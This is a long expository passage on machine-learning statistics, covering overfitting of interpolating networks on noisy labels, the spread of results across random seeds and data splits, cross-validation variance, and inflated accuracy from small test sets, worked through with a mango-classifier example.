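A classifier needs only the right sign, but a network that predicts a quantity can be wrong by any amount, so the choice of error measure matters. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies the two-layer network with the smallest weights that passes through every noisy value, for one feature between 0 and 1. The same network's overfitting is tempered when measured by average absolute error but catastrophic when measured by average squared error.

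The difference comes from spikes. The minimum-norm network uses few bends, so in some gaps between training points it extends the lines from both sides until they meet. If the two points on each side of the gap are very close together and have different noisy values, those lines are steep and the network goes far above or below the data. The spike's height is roughly the width of its gap divided by the larger of the two neighbouring gaps.

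Spikes whose neighbouring gaps are both ten times smaller than usual are ten times taller but about 100 times rarer, because two gaps have to be small at once. They therefore contribute ten times less to the absolute error, and the total absolute error stays finite however small the gaps get. The squared error of each spike is 100 times larger, which offsets the rarity, so every scale of gap contributes about the same amount. The total squared error therefore grows without limit as more data bring ever smaller gaps.

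Joshi and colleagues also showed that the mean absolute error is infinite when averaged over all possible training sets, because rare sets produce enormous errors beyond the first and last points. If the training points are evenly spaced, spikes can at most double in height, and overfitting is tempered under every measure they considered. Their theorems concern the minimum-norm network, and nobody has shown that gradient descent finds it in this kind of regression.

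### Smooth fits and narrow spikes

In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) studied functions of a fixed number of features that interpolate noisy values and are nearly as smooth as possible, as measured by the size of their derivatives. They proved that, for a certain range of smoothness measures, the error of these functions stays above the minimum by a constant, however many examples there are. A smooth function cannot return to the right value immediately after passing through a wrong one, so it is wrong in a neighbourhood of each isolated noisy point. Together these neighbourhoods still fill a fixed share of the space as the number of examples grows.

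Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved that benign overfitting is possible in as few as two dimensions. In their network, almost all hidden units are initially active only on tiny patches of a sphere, and the patches shrink as the training set grows. These units fit the noise at the training points, while the remaining units learn a smooth prediction equivalent to a penalised fit.

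The results are compatible because these spikes are much steeper than the smoothest interpolator would be. Standard starting weights do not create such units, and the training time in the proof grows roughly with the cube of the number of examples. The proof therefore shows that a network can overfit benignly on low-dimensional data, but it does not describe ordinary training.

Large image networks may show a similar division between learning and memorisation. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks without weight decay or augmentation on 2,800 photographs of cats, 2,800 of dogs and 1,400 of cars, with the cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In small, shallow and fixed-feature models, the error on new cat and dog photographs eventually rose as the models memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached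 their lowest error after they had fitted every random label, so early stopping brought no visible benefit.

They explained how this can happen in a simpler model, whose measure of similarity between inputs (its kernel) has two parts. One part learns a linear rule, and the other responds almost only at the training points themselves. On new inputs, the second part acts like a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is too weak, the linear rule fits some of the noise and early stopping is necessary. If it is too strong, the error falls until the end of training but remains higher than it could be. At the boundary between these cases, full interpolation gives a lower error than stopping early at any time with any of the kernels considered. The theory assumes that the numbers of features and examples grow together, so it does not apply to a table with three columns and thousands of rows.

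### Four hundred noisy points around a circle

Olson and colleagues gave a two-dimensional example alongside their comparison on 116 data sets. The inputs fill a square, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1. Inside a circle of radius 0.3 around the centre, the label is always +1. Outside it, the label is +1 with probability 15% and −1 otherwise. They placed 400 training points on an even grid and trained a random forest and a network of the same 10-layer design until both fitted every point. On 10,000 new points, the network was 85% accurate and the forest 84%.

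They put the lowest possible error at approximately 10%, but that would need a circle with a radius of about 0.65, not 0.3. A circle of radius 0.3 has an area of π × 0.3² = 0.283, which is 7.1% of the square's area of 4. The best classifier answers −1 everywhere outside the circle and is wrong there 15% of the time, so the minimum error is 0.929 × 15% = 13.9%. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 86.1%, and the network came within about one percentage point of it.

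Always answering −1 gives 79.0%, because its only errors beyond the unavoidable noise are inside the circle. The nearest-neighbour rule would score about 76%, ignoring the edge of the circle. If the network classified the whole circle correctly, its score implies that it answered +1 on only about 1.6% of the area outside. About 15% of the training points there were labelled +1, so the wrong patches were much smaller than the nearest-neighbour regions.

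If the simulation compared the squared distance with 0.3, the circle would be larger and the ceiling would be 88.5%, 3.5 points above the network's accuracy. The even grid may also have helped the network, because it rules out the very close pairs of points that cause the worst spikes in Joshi and colleagues' results. The data cover only one training set, so the network's one-point lead over the forest is not evidence that networks handle noise better.

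Olson and colleagues explained the network's resistance to noise by comparing it with a random forest. The network's output is a weighted sum of the 100 units in its last hidden layer. Using a linear program, they split those weights into eight sets that add up to the original ones, so that the network is the sum of eight sub-networks. Each sub-network used at most 50 randomly chosen units and classified every training point correctly.

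The sub-networks scored between 79% and 82%, hardly better than always predicting −1, and the correlation between their errors averaged 60%. At a mislabelled training point, all eight have to output the wrong label. A short distance away, some of them have returned to −1, and the sum of all eight can be negative even though others are positive. Averaging therefore shrinks the misclassified regions around mislabelled points, as it does in a random forest.

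The analysis shows that the network can be split this way, but not that averaging is why it generalised. Dividing every weight by eight would also produce eight sub-networks that fit the data, each identical to the full network and scoring 85%. The weaker, less correlated sub-networks appear only because the researchers made each one drop half the units. The researchers did not compare the accuracy of networks that can be split this way with that of similar networks that cannot. All eight sub-networks share the earlier layers, and the researchers did not explain why training makes their errors differ.

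The results on real data are mixed. On tic-tac-toe data, the errors of ten sub-networks had a correlation of only about 0.25, and the full network beat the best of them. On Australian credit data, the best sub-network was about 6% more accurate than the full network, averaged over 25 splits. Part of that lead may be luck, because the best of the ten was chosen by its test score.

### When early stopping or regularisation becomes necessary

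With clean labels and separate classes, a network has no noise to fit, so the results above give no reason to add regularisation. Regularisation is needed when the data have few features, a noticeable share of the labels are wrong or unpredictable, and the accuracy required is close to the ceiling. If a network behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule, a clean accuracy of 99% requires fewer than about 1% wrong labels. Olson's circle suggests that a deep network can tolerate more, but nobody can count on this in advance. More data do not remove tempered overfitting, so the remedy is to correct the labels or stop the network from fitting all of them.

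Early stopping has the most direct support. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network on points in five dimensions whose true value was always 1, with random noise added to each training value. Test error came close to the lowest possible value early in training, but it began to rise once training error fell below the noise level, and it ended above the minimum for every size of training set. In classification, networks whose training was stopped early approached zero clean error as the training set grew, while the same networks trained to interpolation did not.

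Proofs for simpler classifiers also suggest that early stopping helps when labels are noisy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time approaches the Bayes error on noisy data. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) shows that, with flipped labels, interpolating classifiers can need exponentially more examples to do as well as early-stopped ones.

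Large steps can have a similar effect without any deliberate regularisation. In one-dimensional regression experiments in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024), gradient descent found simple functions when the step size was large and began to fit the noise as the step size shrank. Width also matters if the network interpolates, and a network barely large enough to fit noisy data is a particularly bad choice. With 30 noisy points and 30 hidden units, overfitting was catastrophic. With many more units, the fit was smoother and overfitting was only tempered.

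The stopping point has to be chosen on held-out examples, whose labels probably contain the same mistakes. This does little harm if flips are random and equally likely in both classes. When a fraction p of labels is flipped, a classifier with clean accuracy a scores a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p on the noisy labels. With 10% flips, a perfect classifier scores 90% and one with 90% clean accuracy scores 82%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but with enough held-out examples the better classifier should still score higher. If the mistakes follow a pattern, for example if the shopper always marks slightly green mangoes as bad, a network that learns the mistake scores higher on the held-out labels, and neither early stopping nor weight decay can correct it.

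## Why results differ between random seeds

Training the same network twice on the same examples, with the same settings but different random seeds, usually produces two different classifiers. On 50 test mangoes, one may score 100% and the other 92%. The first may be more accurate in general, or it may have classified the four extra mangoes correctly by chance.

### What the seed controls

Besides the starting weights and the order of the examples, the seed can control dropout and the random choice of validation examples for early stopping, as Raste, Singh and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022). Removing some of this randomness does not necessarily make results steadier. They trained networks on four tabular datasets with 50 seeds each, once with dropout and shuffling and once with only the starting weights random. The gap between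 the best and worst seed was wider in the second case on three datasets and about the same on the fourth. Random forests varied less than either kind of network on every dataset, which Raste and colleagues attribute to averaging many trees.

Results can differ between runs even when the seed is fixed. A graphics processor adds numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and rounding errors depend on that order. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs of an image network on a very small training set and attributes it to this effect. The standard deviation was the same over 8 runs as over 80.

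Training magnifies small differences, so a rounding error can matter. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs on CIFAR-10, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

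In long runs, the effects of different sources of randomness on test accuracy do not add together. Varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points over 4,000 runs, compared with 0.160 when the order of examples and the augmentation also varied. In short runs, each source accounted for only part of the spread.

### Agreement on the training set, disagreement elsewhere

In the earlier two-weight model, training reaches w₁ + w₂ = 2 from every seed but doesn't change the starting difference between the weights, s = w₁ − w₂, so it ends at w₁ = 1 + s/2 and w₂ = 1 − s/2. For a new example with features (1, 0.8), the output is 1.8 + 0.1s, which is positive for any reasonable starting weights, so every seed gives the same class. For an example with features (1, −1), the output is s, so the predicted class depends only on the seed.

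Interpolation fixes a network's predictions at the training examples. Near those examples, networks trained from most seeds make the same prediction, but the starting weights have more influence in gaps between examples and close to the decision boundary. By contrast, a linear model with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution, and Jordan found that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.01 points between runs.

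Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how often their robustness can be proved. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that averaged 99.47% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. The scores were close partly because training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4%. For each of 100 test images, they used a program to try to prove that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. The proof succeeded for 54% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 points. Some networks may be harder to verify rather than less robust, since the program stopped after five minutes per image.

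Models trained with different seeds can also perform similarly on one source of data and differently on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six seeds of a speech recogniser differed in word error by at most 0.04 points on one collection of recordings and by up to 8.57 points on another.

### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The 1.8-point gap between the best and worst seeds was large enough to support a publication, so Picard warned that researchers who try many variants may be searching for a lucky seed without knowing it. In longer runs with 500 seeds, the spread did not narrow after accuracy levelled off, which led Picard to conclude that some seeds are intrinsically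 better than others.

The range alone does not support that conclusion. Ten thousand draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points would typically span about 1.8 points, even if every network had the same true accuracy and differed only by chance on the test images.

Jordan tested whether the advantage of a lucky random seed carries over to new images. He trained 60,000 networks for 64 epochs each. Their mean test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. He then split the 10,000 test images in half and ranked the networks on one half. On the other half, the best quarter averaged only 0.02 points higher than the rest, and the single best network was no better than average.

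The explanation is that the networks made nearly independent errors. If εᵢ is the share of seeds that misclassify test example i, and errors on different examples are independent, then the variance of test error between seeds is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test examples. Images that every seed gets right, or every seed gets wrong, contribute nothing. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between seeds by only 0.033 points. After just 4 epochs of training, by contrast, the formula predicted 0.22 points and the observed value was 0.56, so those networks differed in quality.

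By this formula, independent errors with an average rate of e cannot produce a variance above e(1 − e)/n. A clearly larger variance over many runs means that some seeds are better than others.

Both Picard and Jordan used weight decay, and Jordan also used data augmentation, so their results may not hold for unregularised networks. When Jordan removed augmentation, mean accuracy fell to 87.5%. Keeping augmentation but removing 80% of the training images gave about the same mean, but the variance was 3.5 times as large without augmentation, a difference he could not explain.

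### Picking the best of twenty

Luck has a much larger effect on a small test set. Suppose there are 50 test mangoes. Every seed classifies 45 of them correctly, and each of the other five is classified correctly in half the runs, independently. Mean accuracy is then 95%, and the standard deviation across seeds is √(5 × 0.25)/50, or 2.2 percentage points.

A run scores 100% if it classifies all five doubtful mangoes correctly, which has a probability of 1/32. Among 20 seeds, the probability that at least one scores 100% is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%, and the probability that at least one scores 98% or more is 98%. A shopper who trains 20 networks and reports the best will therefore almost always report near-perfect accuracy. But if the mangoes in the market are like those in the test set, the chosen network will classify only about 95% of them correctly.

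When researchers choose a seed by its test score, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate of the network's accuracy on new data. They can instead choose the seed on a validation set and measure the chosen network on a separate test set, or report the mean and spread of test accuracy over all the seeds, including those that failed.

### When one seed really is better

Now suppose that the five doubtful mangoes all lie in one corner of the colour–softness square, where there are no training examples. The network trained from each seed labels the whole corner either correctly or incorrectly. Mean accuracy is still 95%, but half the runs score 100% and half score 90%, so the standard deviation rises to 5 points. If a tenth of the market's mangoes fall in that corner, the networks that score 100% would also do better on new test mangoes.

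Errors are more likely to be correlated in this way when training data are scarce. With 100 training mangoes, about 13 of the 64 cells in the mango square stay empty, and the network tends to classify the test mangoes in an empty cell either all correctly or all incorrectly.

The binary-weight networks of Pakman and colleagues show how large the differences can be. Their paper gives a spread beside each mean accuracy without defining it, but it is probably the standard deviation between runs. These are the spreads in percentage points for networks trained on small batches:

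| Data set and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 5.3 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, deeper | 10.1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| MNIST, wider | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 test images, independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.5 points at any error rate. Nearly all these spreads are far larger, so the networks must have differed in true accuracy. The spread also rose between 30 and 300 images in three of the five rows. Training on the full set at each step usually gave steadier results. For the basic network on MNIST, the spread with this method fell from 3.5 points to 0.8 and then 0.5.

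The variance in test scores between runs can also peak at an intermediate training size. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict quantities, with 50 runs at each of nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples. For networks that also predicted their own uncertainty, the variance on a robot-arm data set jumped at 500 examples. On bicycle-rental data, a single run at the worst training size came within 10% of the 50-run average only 5.9% of the time. Each run also drew new training examples, so the seed was not the only cause. The peaks shrank when Zhan and colleagues changed the loss, and variance usually fell smoothly with two other methods, so the peaks do not occur with every training method.

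Networks trained on a small dataset with different seeds can still be about equally accurate. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT on the same 3,668 sentence pairs, with 1,000 seeds. He estimated that true accuracy varied between seeds by 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger one, whose training was unstable. It therefore made sense to train the larger model with several seeds and keep the one that did best on validation data. But for the smaller model, the top 15% of seeds on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

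### Networks that are barely large enough

Some seeds fail when a network has only just enough units for its task. The standard example is XOR, in which two features are each +1 or −1 and the label is +1 when they are equal. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, studied a network that adds the outputs of k ReLU units and subtracts those of k others. They proved that with k = 2, which is enough to represent XOR, gradient descent from small random weights misclassifies at least one of the four possible inputs in at least 75% of runs.

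Results differ between seeds because a ReLU unit learns nothing from a point where its output is zero. One adding unit has to respond to (1, 1) and another to (−1, −1). These points are opposite, so each unit starts out responding to exactly one of them, and two units cover both points with probability ½. Two subtracting units have the same chance of covering (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so all four points are covered with probability ¼. With k units of each kind, the probability is (1 − 2^(1−k))², which is 88% for k = 5 and 99.6% for k = 10.

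A failure on XOR is easy to spot because the training error stays above zero. Brutzkus and Globerson also constructed a task on which a network can fail despite zero training error. Each input is a list of pairs, labelled +1 if any pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If nearly every positive training example contains both patterns, a network that detects only (1, 1) can fit the training set but misclassify a new input that contains only (−1, −1). Among runs with zero training error, larger networks had lower test error because they were more likely to start with detectors for both patterns.

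The search gets harder when more features interact. In a parity task that depends on 3 of 50 inputs, there are 19,600 possible trios. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved that gradient-based training needs enough of some combination of network size, training steps, data and luck. They ran 50 trials for each combination of width and training-set size, and found that extra width could make up for fewer examples. Each hidden unit is a separate chance to find the right trio, so a wider network has more chances.

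Depth can make narrow networks fail before training begins. In simulations from *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018), a ten-layer ReLU network gave the same output for every input in about 1% of random initialisations at width 10, more than 10% at width 5 and more than 60% at width 3. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) found that small networks also often get stuck at poor solutions during training, and that a few extra units make this much rarer.

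### The peak near the interpolation threshold

As a network grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak near the smallest size that fits the training set, and then fall again. Researchers call this pattern *double descent* and call the size at the peak the *interpolation threshold*. The variance between seeds can also peak at this threshold.

Linear regression shows why extra weights make the fit more stable. With one training example and one weight, the only exact fit is the label divided by the feature. If the feature happens to be 0.01 and the label is off by 0.1, the weight is off by 10. With more features, the error of the smallest weights that fit the example is the label's error divided by the length of the feature vector, which is rarely tiny when there are many features. If the features are d independent standard normal draws, the average squared error of the weights is infinite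 for d = 1 or 2, and it is the squared label error divided by d − 2 for larger d.

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, found a similar pattern in unregularised five-layer networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They trained on 10,000 images, each reduced to ten numbers. Every step used the full training set, so only the starting weights differed between the 20 runs at each size. Both the test error and the variance of the networks' outputs peaked at the threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit the training data, and then fell slowly as the networks grew. A network at the threshold has to scale up its outputs greatly to fit the data, which magnifies the differences caused by the starting weights.

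*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports from earlier work that wrong labels make the peak higher. With clean data there may be no peak. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) trained unregularised networks on 10,000 complete MNIST images with five seeds per width. The last column shows the largest standard deviation that independent errors could produce on the 10,000 test images.

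| Units per layer | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Limit for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.1% | 89.7% | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% | 0.0 | 0.21 |
| 128 | 100% | 96.7% | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 100% | 96.9% | 0.0 | 0.17 |

Test error never rises in these results, so they show only a single descent, although Johannsen describes them as consistent with double descent. The narrowest networks probably differed in true accuracy between seeds, while from 32 units on the spread is small enough to be chance variation on the test images. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Johannsen also reports a peak for image networks on CIFAR-10, at a size where test accuracy was 27.6% with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. Those networks fitted only 45.8% of the training images, so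 they were far from interpolating, and unstable training is a likelier cause of the peak.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that theory can characterise the peak rigorously in linear regression and related methods, but that there is still no full account for deep networks.

### Averaging several networks

If some of the test error comes from the random starting weights, averaging the outputs of networks trained with different seeds should reduce it. When Geiger and colleagues averaged 20 networks, the test error was almost constant across network sizes above the threshold. Larger networks therefore did better on that task mostly because their outputs varied less between seeds.

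Geiger and colleagues also estimated how fast the error falls. If the average network's decision boundary is close to the best one, a small shift in the boundary adds an error proportional to the square of the shift. For wide networks, the typical shift is proportional to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of weights, so the extra error is proportional to N^(−1/2). Averaging n networks divides the shift by √n and the extra error by n. Quadrupling the number of weights therefore halves the extra error, while averaging four networks of the original size cuts it to a quarter for about the same computation. This is a scaling argument, not a proof, and they warn that averaging helps less right at the threshold, where the outputs vary too much.

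On CIFAR-10, their convolutional networks slightly above the threshold averaged 67–72% accuracy individually and about 80.5% when combined in groups of 20. The widest single networks reached about 77.5%. Jordan also found that combining networks trained without augmentation raised accuracy substantially, from 87.5% to 91.2%.

Averaging over seeds cannot remove every error. Earlier researchers found that groups of networks tend to be calibrated, meaning that if 90% of the networks classify certain mangoes as good, about 90% of those mangoes are good. A majority vote is then wrong on about 10% of them, while a single network is wrong on about 18%, by the same arithmetic as for the nearest-neighbour rule on noisy test labels. With two classes and a calibrated group, voting can at most halve the error.

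Calibration also makes it possible to estimate the error rate without test labels. Networks trained from two seeds disagree on those mangoes 18% of the time, the same as a single network's error rate, and Jordan gives a short proof that the two rates are equal in general for calibrated networks. The shopper can therefore train two networks and count how often they disagree on unlabelled mangoes. The estimate is too low if networks from all the seeds make the same mistake, for example because they all rely on a misleading feature or have learned the same systematic labelling error.

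## Why results differ between data splits

A new data split can change a test score in two ways. It changes the test examples, so the same network can score differently, and it changes the training examples, which produces a different network. On small data sets, the split usually affects the score more than the random seed does.

Raste and colleagues compared the effects of the data split and the random seed on their network, in which only the starting weights were random. They trained it on 50 splits with one fixed seed, then with 50 seeds on one fixed split. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 19,020 simulated telescope recordings, the gap between the best and worst AUC was 0.018 across splits and 0.006 across seeds. On a million mortgages, the gaps were 0.018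 and 0.013. The split still mattered with that much data, probably because only 1% of the mortgages belonged to the rarer class.

### The same network on different test examples

Suppose the shopper has 150 mangoes, trains on 120 and tests on the other 30, and the network gets all 30 right. A network with true error p does this with probability (1 − p)³⁰. That probability is 5% when p is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence a perfect score is compatible with a true error of up to 9.5%.

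Surgeons use the same calculation for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper 95% limit on the risk as about 3/n after n operations without a complication. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Test examples, all correct | True error could be as high as | Chance of this score at 95% true accuracy | Chance of this score at 99% true accuracy |
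|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | almost 0 | 5% |

A network that misclassifies one mango in twenty will still get every mango right on about one in five random test sets of 30. Showing with 95% confidence that a network's true accuracy is above 99% takes 299 test mangoes with no errors, or 473 with one error.

The spread of scores follows from the same arithmetic. For a network with true accuracy a, the standard deviation of test accuracy on n examples is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 4.0 points for a = 95% and n = 30. Suppose training on different splits gives networks whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(4.0² + 2²), or 4.5 points. Most of that variation comes from which mangoes happen to be in the test set. With 1,000 test mangoes,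 the choice of mangoes would contribute only 0.7 points, and most of the variation would come from differences between the networks.

### Different training examples, different network

In a small sample, a few examples can determine where the boundary runs. Suppose that only three of the 150 mangoes are both very soft and green, and that the network needs at least two of them in training to place the boundary correctly in that corner. With 30 test mangoes, there are three kinds of outcome:

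- In 51% of random splits, all three go into the training set. The network learns the corner, but the test set contains nothing to check it.
- In 39%, one goes into the test set, and the network gets it right.
- In the remaining 10%, two or three go into the test set. The network has too little to learn from and gets them wrong, so it scores 93% at best.

The two effects of a split are therefore linked. Every sampled mango missing from the training set is in the test set, so the networks trained on the fewest mangoes from the corner are tested on the most. Re-splitting exposes this weakness, but not a corner that the whole sample misses. If 1% of the market's mangoes lie in some corner, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance of containing none of them.

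The same thing happens with real patients. In *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, An, Park and colleagues (2021) plotted brain tumours by two measures of their shape and drew a straight boundary between low-grade and high-grade ones. On one split, the boundary separated the training patients fairly well, with a cross-validated AUC of 0.80, but many test patients fell on the wrong side and the test AUC was 0.55. On another split of the same patients, the cross-validated AUC was 0.61 and the test AUC was 0.89.

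### How large the spread is in practice

An and colleagues repeated their study on 1,000 random splits, each with 70% of the patients for training. The study had an easier task, telling one kind of brain tumour from metastases, and a harder one, grading meningiomas. They also ran both tasks on a random half of the patients.

| Task | Patients | Mean test AUC | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|---|
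| Easier | 167 | 0.928 | 0.038 |
| Easier, half the patients | about 84 | 0.879 | 0.072 |
| Harder | 258 | 0.799 | 0.045 |
| Harder, half the patients | 129 | 0.697 | 0.073 |

The method was a linear classifier that sets many of its weights to zero, so it used no random starting weights. On one split of the easier task, the test AUC was 0.995, with a 95% interval of 0.985 to 1.000. A paper based on that split alone would have reported near-perfect results. But the average over all splits was 0.928, far below the interval, because the interval accounts only for the choice of test patients and treats the classifier as fixed.

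A published result can come from a lucky split even if nobody looked for one. A 2019 guide to machine learning for public administration reported 86.7% precision, on one split of 200 tweets, for boosted trees trained to recognise tweets about an agency's moral reputation. This means that 86.7% of the tweets the classifier flagged were about moral reputation. de Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, reproduced that figure exactly, then reran the analysis on 1,000 splits of 140 training and 60 test tweets. Precision ranged from 30% to 100%, with a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 14 points. Only six splits matched or beat the published figure.

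De Vos and Verberne attribute the spread to an unstable model, and the data partly support this, since preprocessing had removed 95% of the words and left 15% of the tweets with no usable word. But the test sets were too small to measure precision reliably. About 25 of the 60 test tweets concerned moral reputation, and the classifier found only 30% of them. At a precision of 67%, that means it flagged about 11 tweets per split. Precision measured on 11 tweets has a standard deviation of about 14 points even if the classifier never changes, so chance differences between test sets could explain nearly all of the spread.

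Some splits are harder for every method. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) reports that the best of its deep-learning methods ranged from 83.8% to 88.9% over five splits, and that the methods tended to do better or worse on the same splits. When Raste and colleagues crossed ten splits with ten seeds on bicycle-rental data, the same three splits gave the lowest errors for all four algorithms. Two methods are therefore comparable only if they use the same splits.

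### Cross-validation and why its scores are correlated

In k-fold cross-validation with k = 5, the 150 mangoes are split into five groups (folds) of 30. Each fold serves once as the test set for a network trained on the other 120 mangoes. Repeated cross-validation shuffles the mangoes into new folds and repeats the process.

The scores are not independent measurements. Any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their mangoes, and each test mango helps to train the other four networks. If σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits, the average over K splits has variance

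σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K.

As the number of splits K grows, the variance of the average accuracy falls towards τ, the covariance between the results of two splits, rather than towards zero. A common approximation sets τ to σ², the variance of a single split's result, times the share of examples held out. With 20% held out and σ = 4 percentage points, the standard deviation of the average is 2.4 points after 5 splits and 2.0 after 20, and it never falls below about 1.8.

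Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that this approximation is too pessimistic for many methods. They measured how much larger a single test set would have to be to give as steady an estimate as repeated splitting. With 20% of the data held out, the approximation implies that even unlimited splitting is equivalent to a test set at most five times larger. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, did level off at about 5 times after 200 splits, but a small neural network reached 10. For three convolutional networks classifying tissue images, 20 splits were equivalent to a test set 5 to 9 times larger. The approximation works best when different training sets produce the same mistakes. Networks trained on different splits often disagree about the same test example, so averaging removes more of the noise.

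Many researchers retrain a network several times on one split and report the average, which removes much less noise than using a new split each time. Eve and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated task of predicting a quantity from 100 training examples. With 20 fits each, using new splits made the standard deviation 1.7 to 2.0 times smaller than retraining on one split (1.7 for the neural network). Retraining averages out the mistakes that vary from run to run, but every run still faces the same easy or hard test examples. For the network, 20 retrainings reduced the noise only as much as a test set 2.1 times larger would. For ridge regression, retraining didn't reduce the noise at all, because every run gave the same result.

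O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, divide the variance into a part due to the sample, which re-splitting cannot remove, and a part due to the random assignment of examples to splits. K-fold cross-validation largely avoids the second part because it tests every example equally often. If five independent random splits each hold out 20% of the examples, any given example has a 33% chance of never being tested. In experiments by Eve and colleagues, five-fold cross-validation was better than five random splits for one of the image networks, but after 20 splits the two methods gave similar results.

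A cross-validated score describes a training procedure rather than one particular network. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population, not the error of the model at hand. They also warned that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats the folds as independent.

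Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested 95% confidence intervals from cross-validation on more than 1,800 tabular data sets, setting aside half of each to determine the true score. Intervals calculated from the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by √5 contained the true score only 55% of the time. Without the division by √5, coverage rose to about 87%. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, derived intervals that are accurate in large samples if the learning algorithm is stable, but a small network with a few decisive training examples may not be stable.

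If all five folds score 100%, the standard deviation is zero, so the usual confidence interval has zero width and is uninformative. An interval based on the number of examples is more useful. Getting all 150 mangoes right is compatible with a true error of up to about 2%, although this is approximate because five different networks made the predictions.

Bootstrapping can overstate the accuracy of interpolating networks, a flaw that cross-validation does not share. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains models on samples drawn with replacement and measures how much worse each model does on the original data than on its own sample. It then subtracts the average drop from the accuracy on the training data. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples, and an interpolating network gets all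 of those right. If the labels were coin flips, it would also get about half of the other 37% right, scoring about 82% on the original data. Subtracting this 18-point drop from the training accuracy of 100% would give a corrected accuracy of 82%, when the true accuracy is 50%.

### How a perfect score can be false

Random variation makes scores too high about as often as too low, but published scores from small samples tend to be too high. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The median sample was 80 people, and studies with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Selective publication could produce this pattern, because high scores occur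 by chance more often in small samples. A classifier with 70% true accuracy scores 85% or more on 20 test subjects about one time in ten, and almost never on 200.

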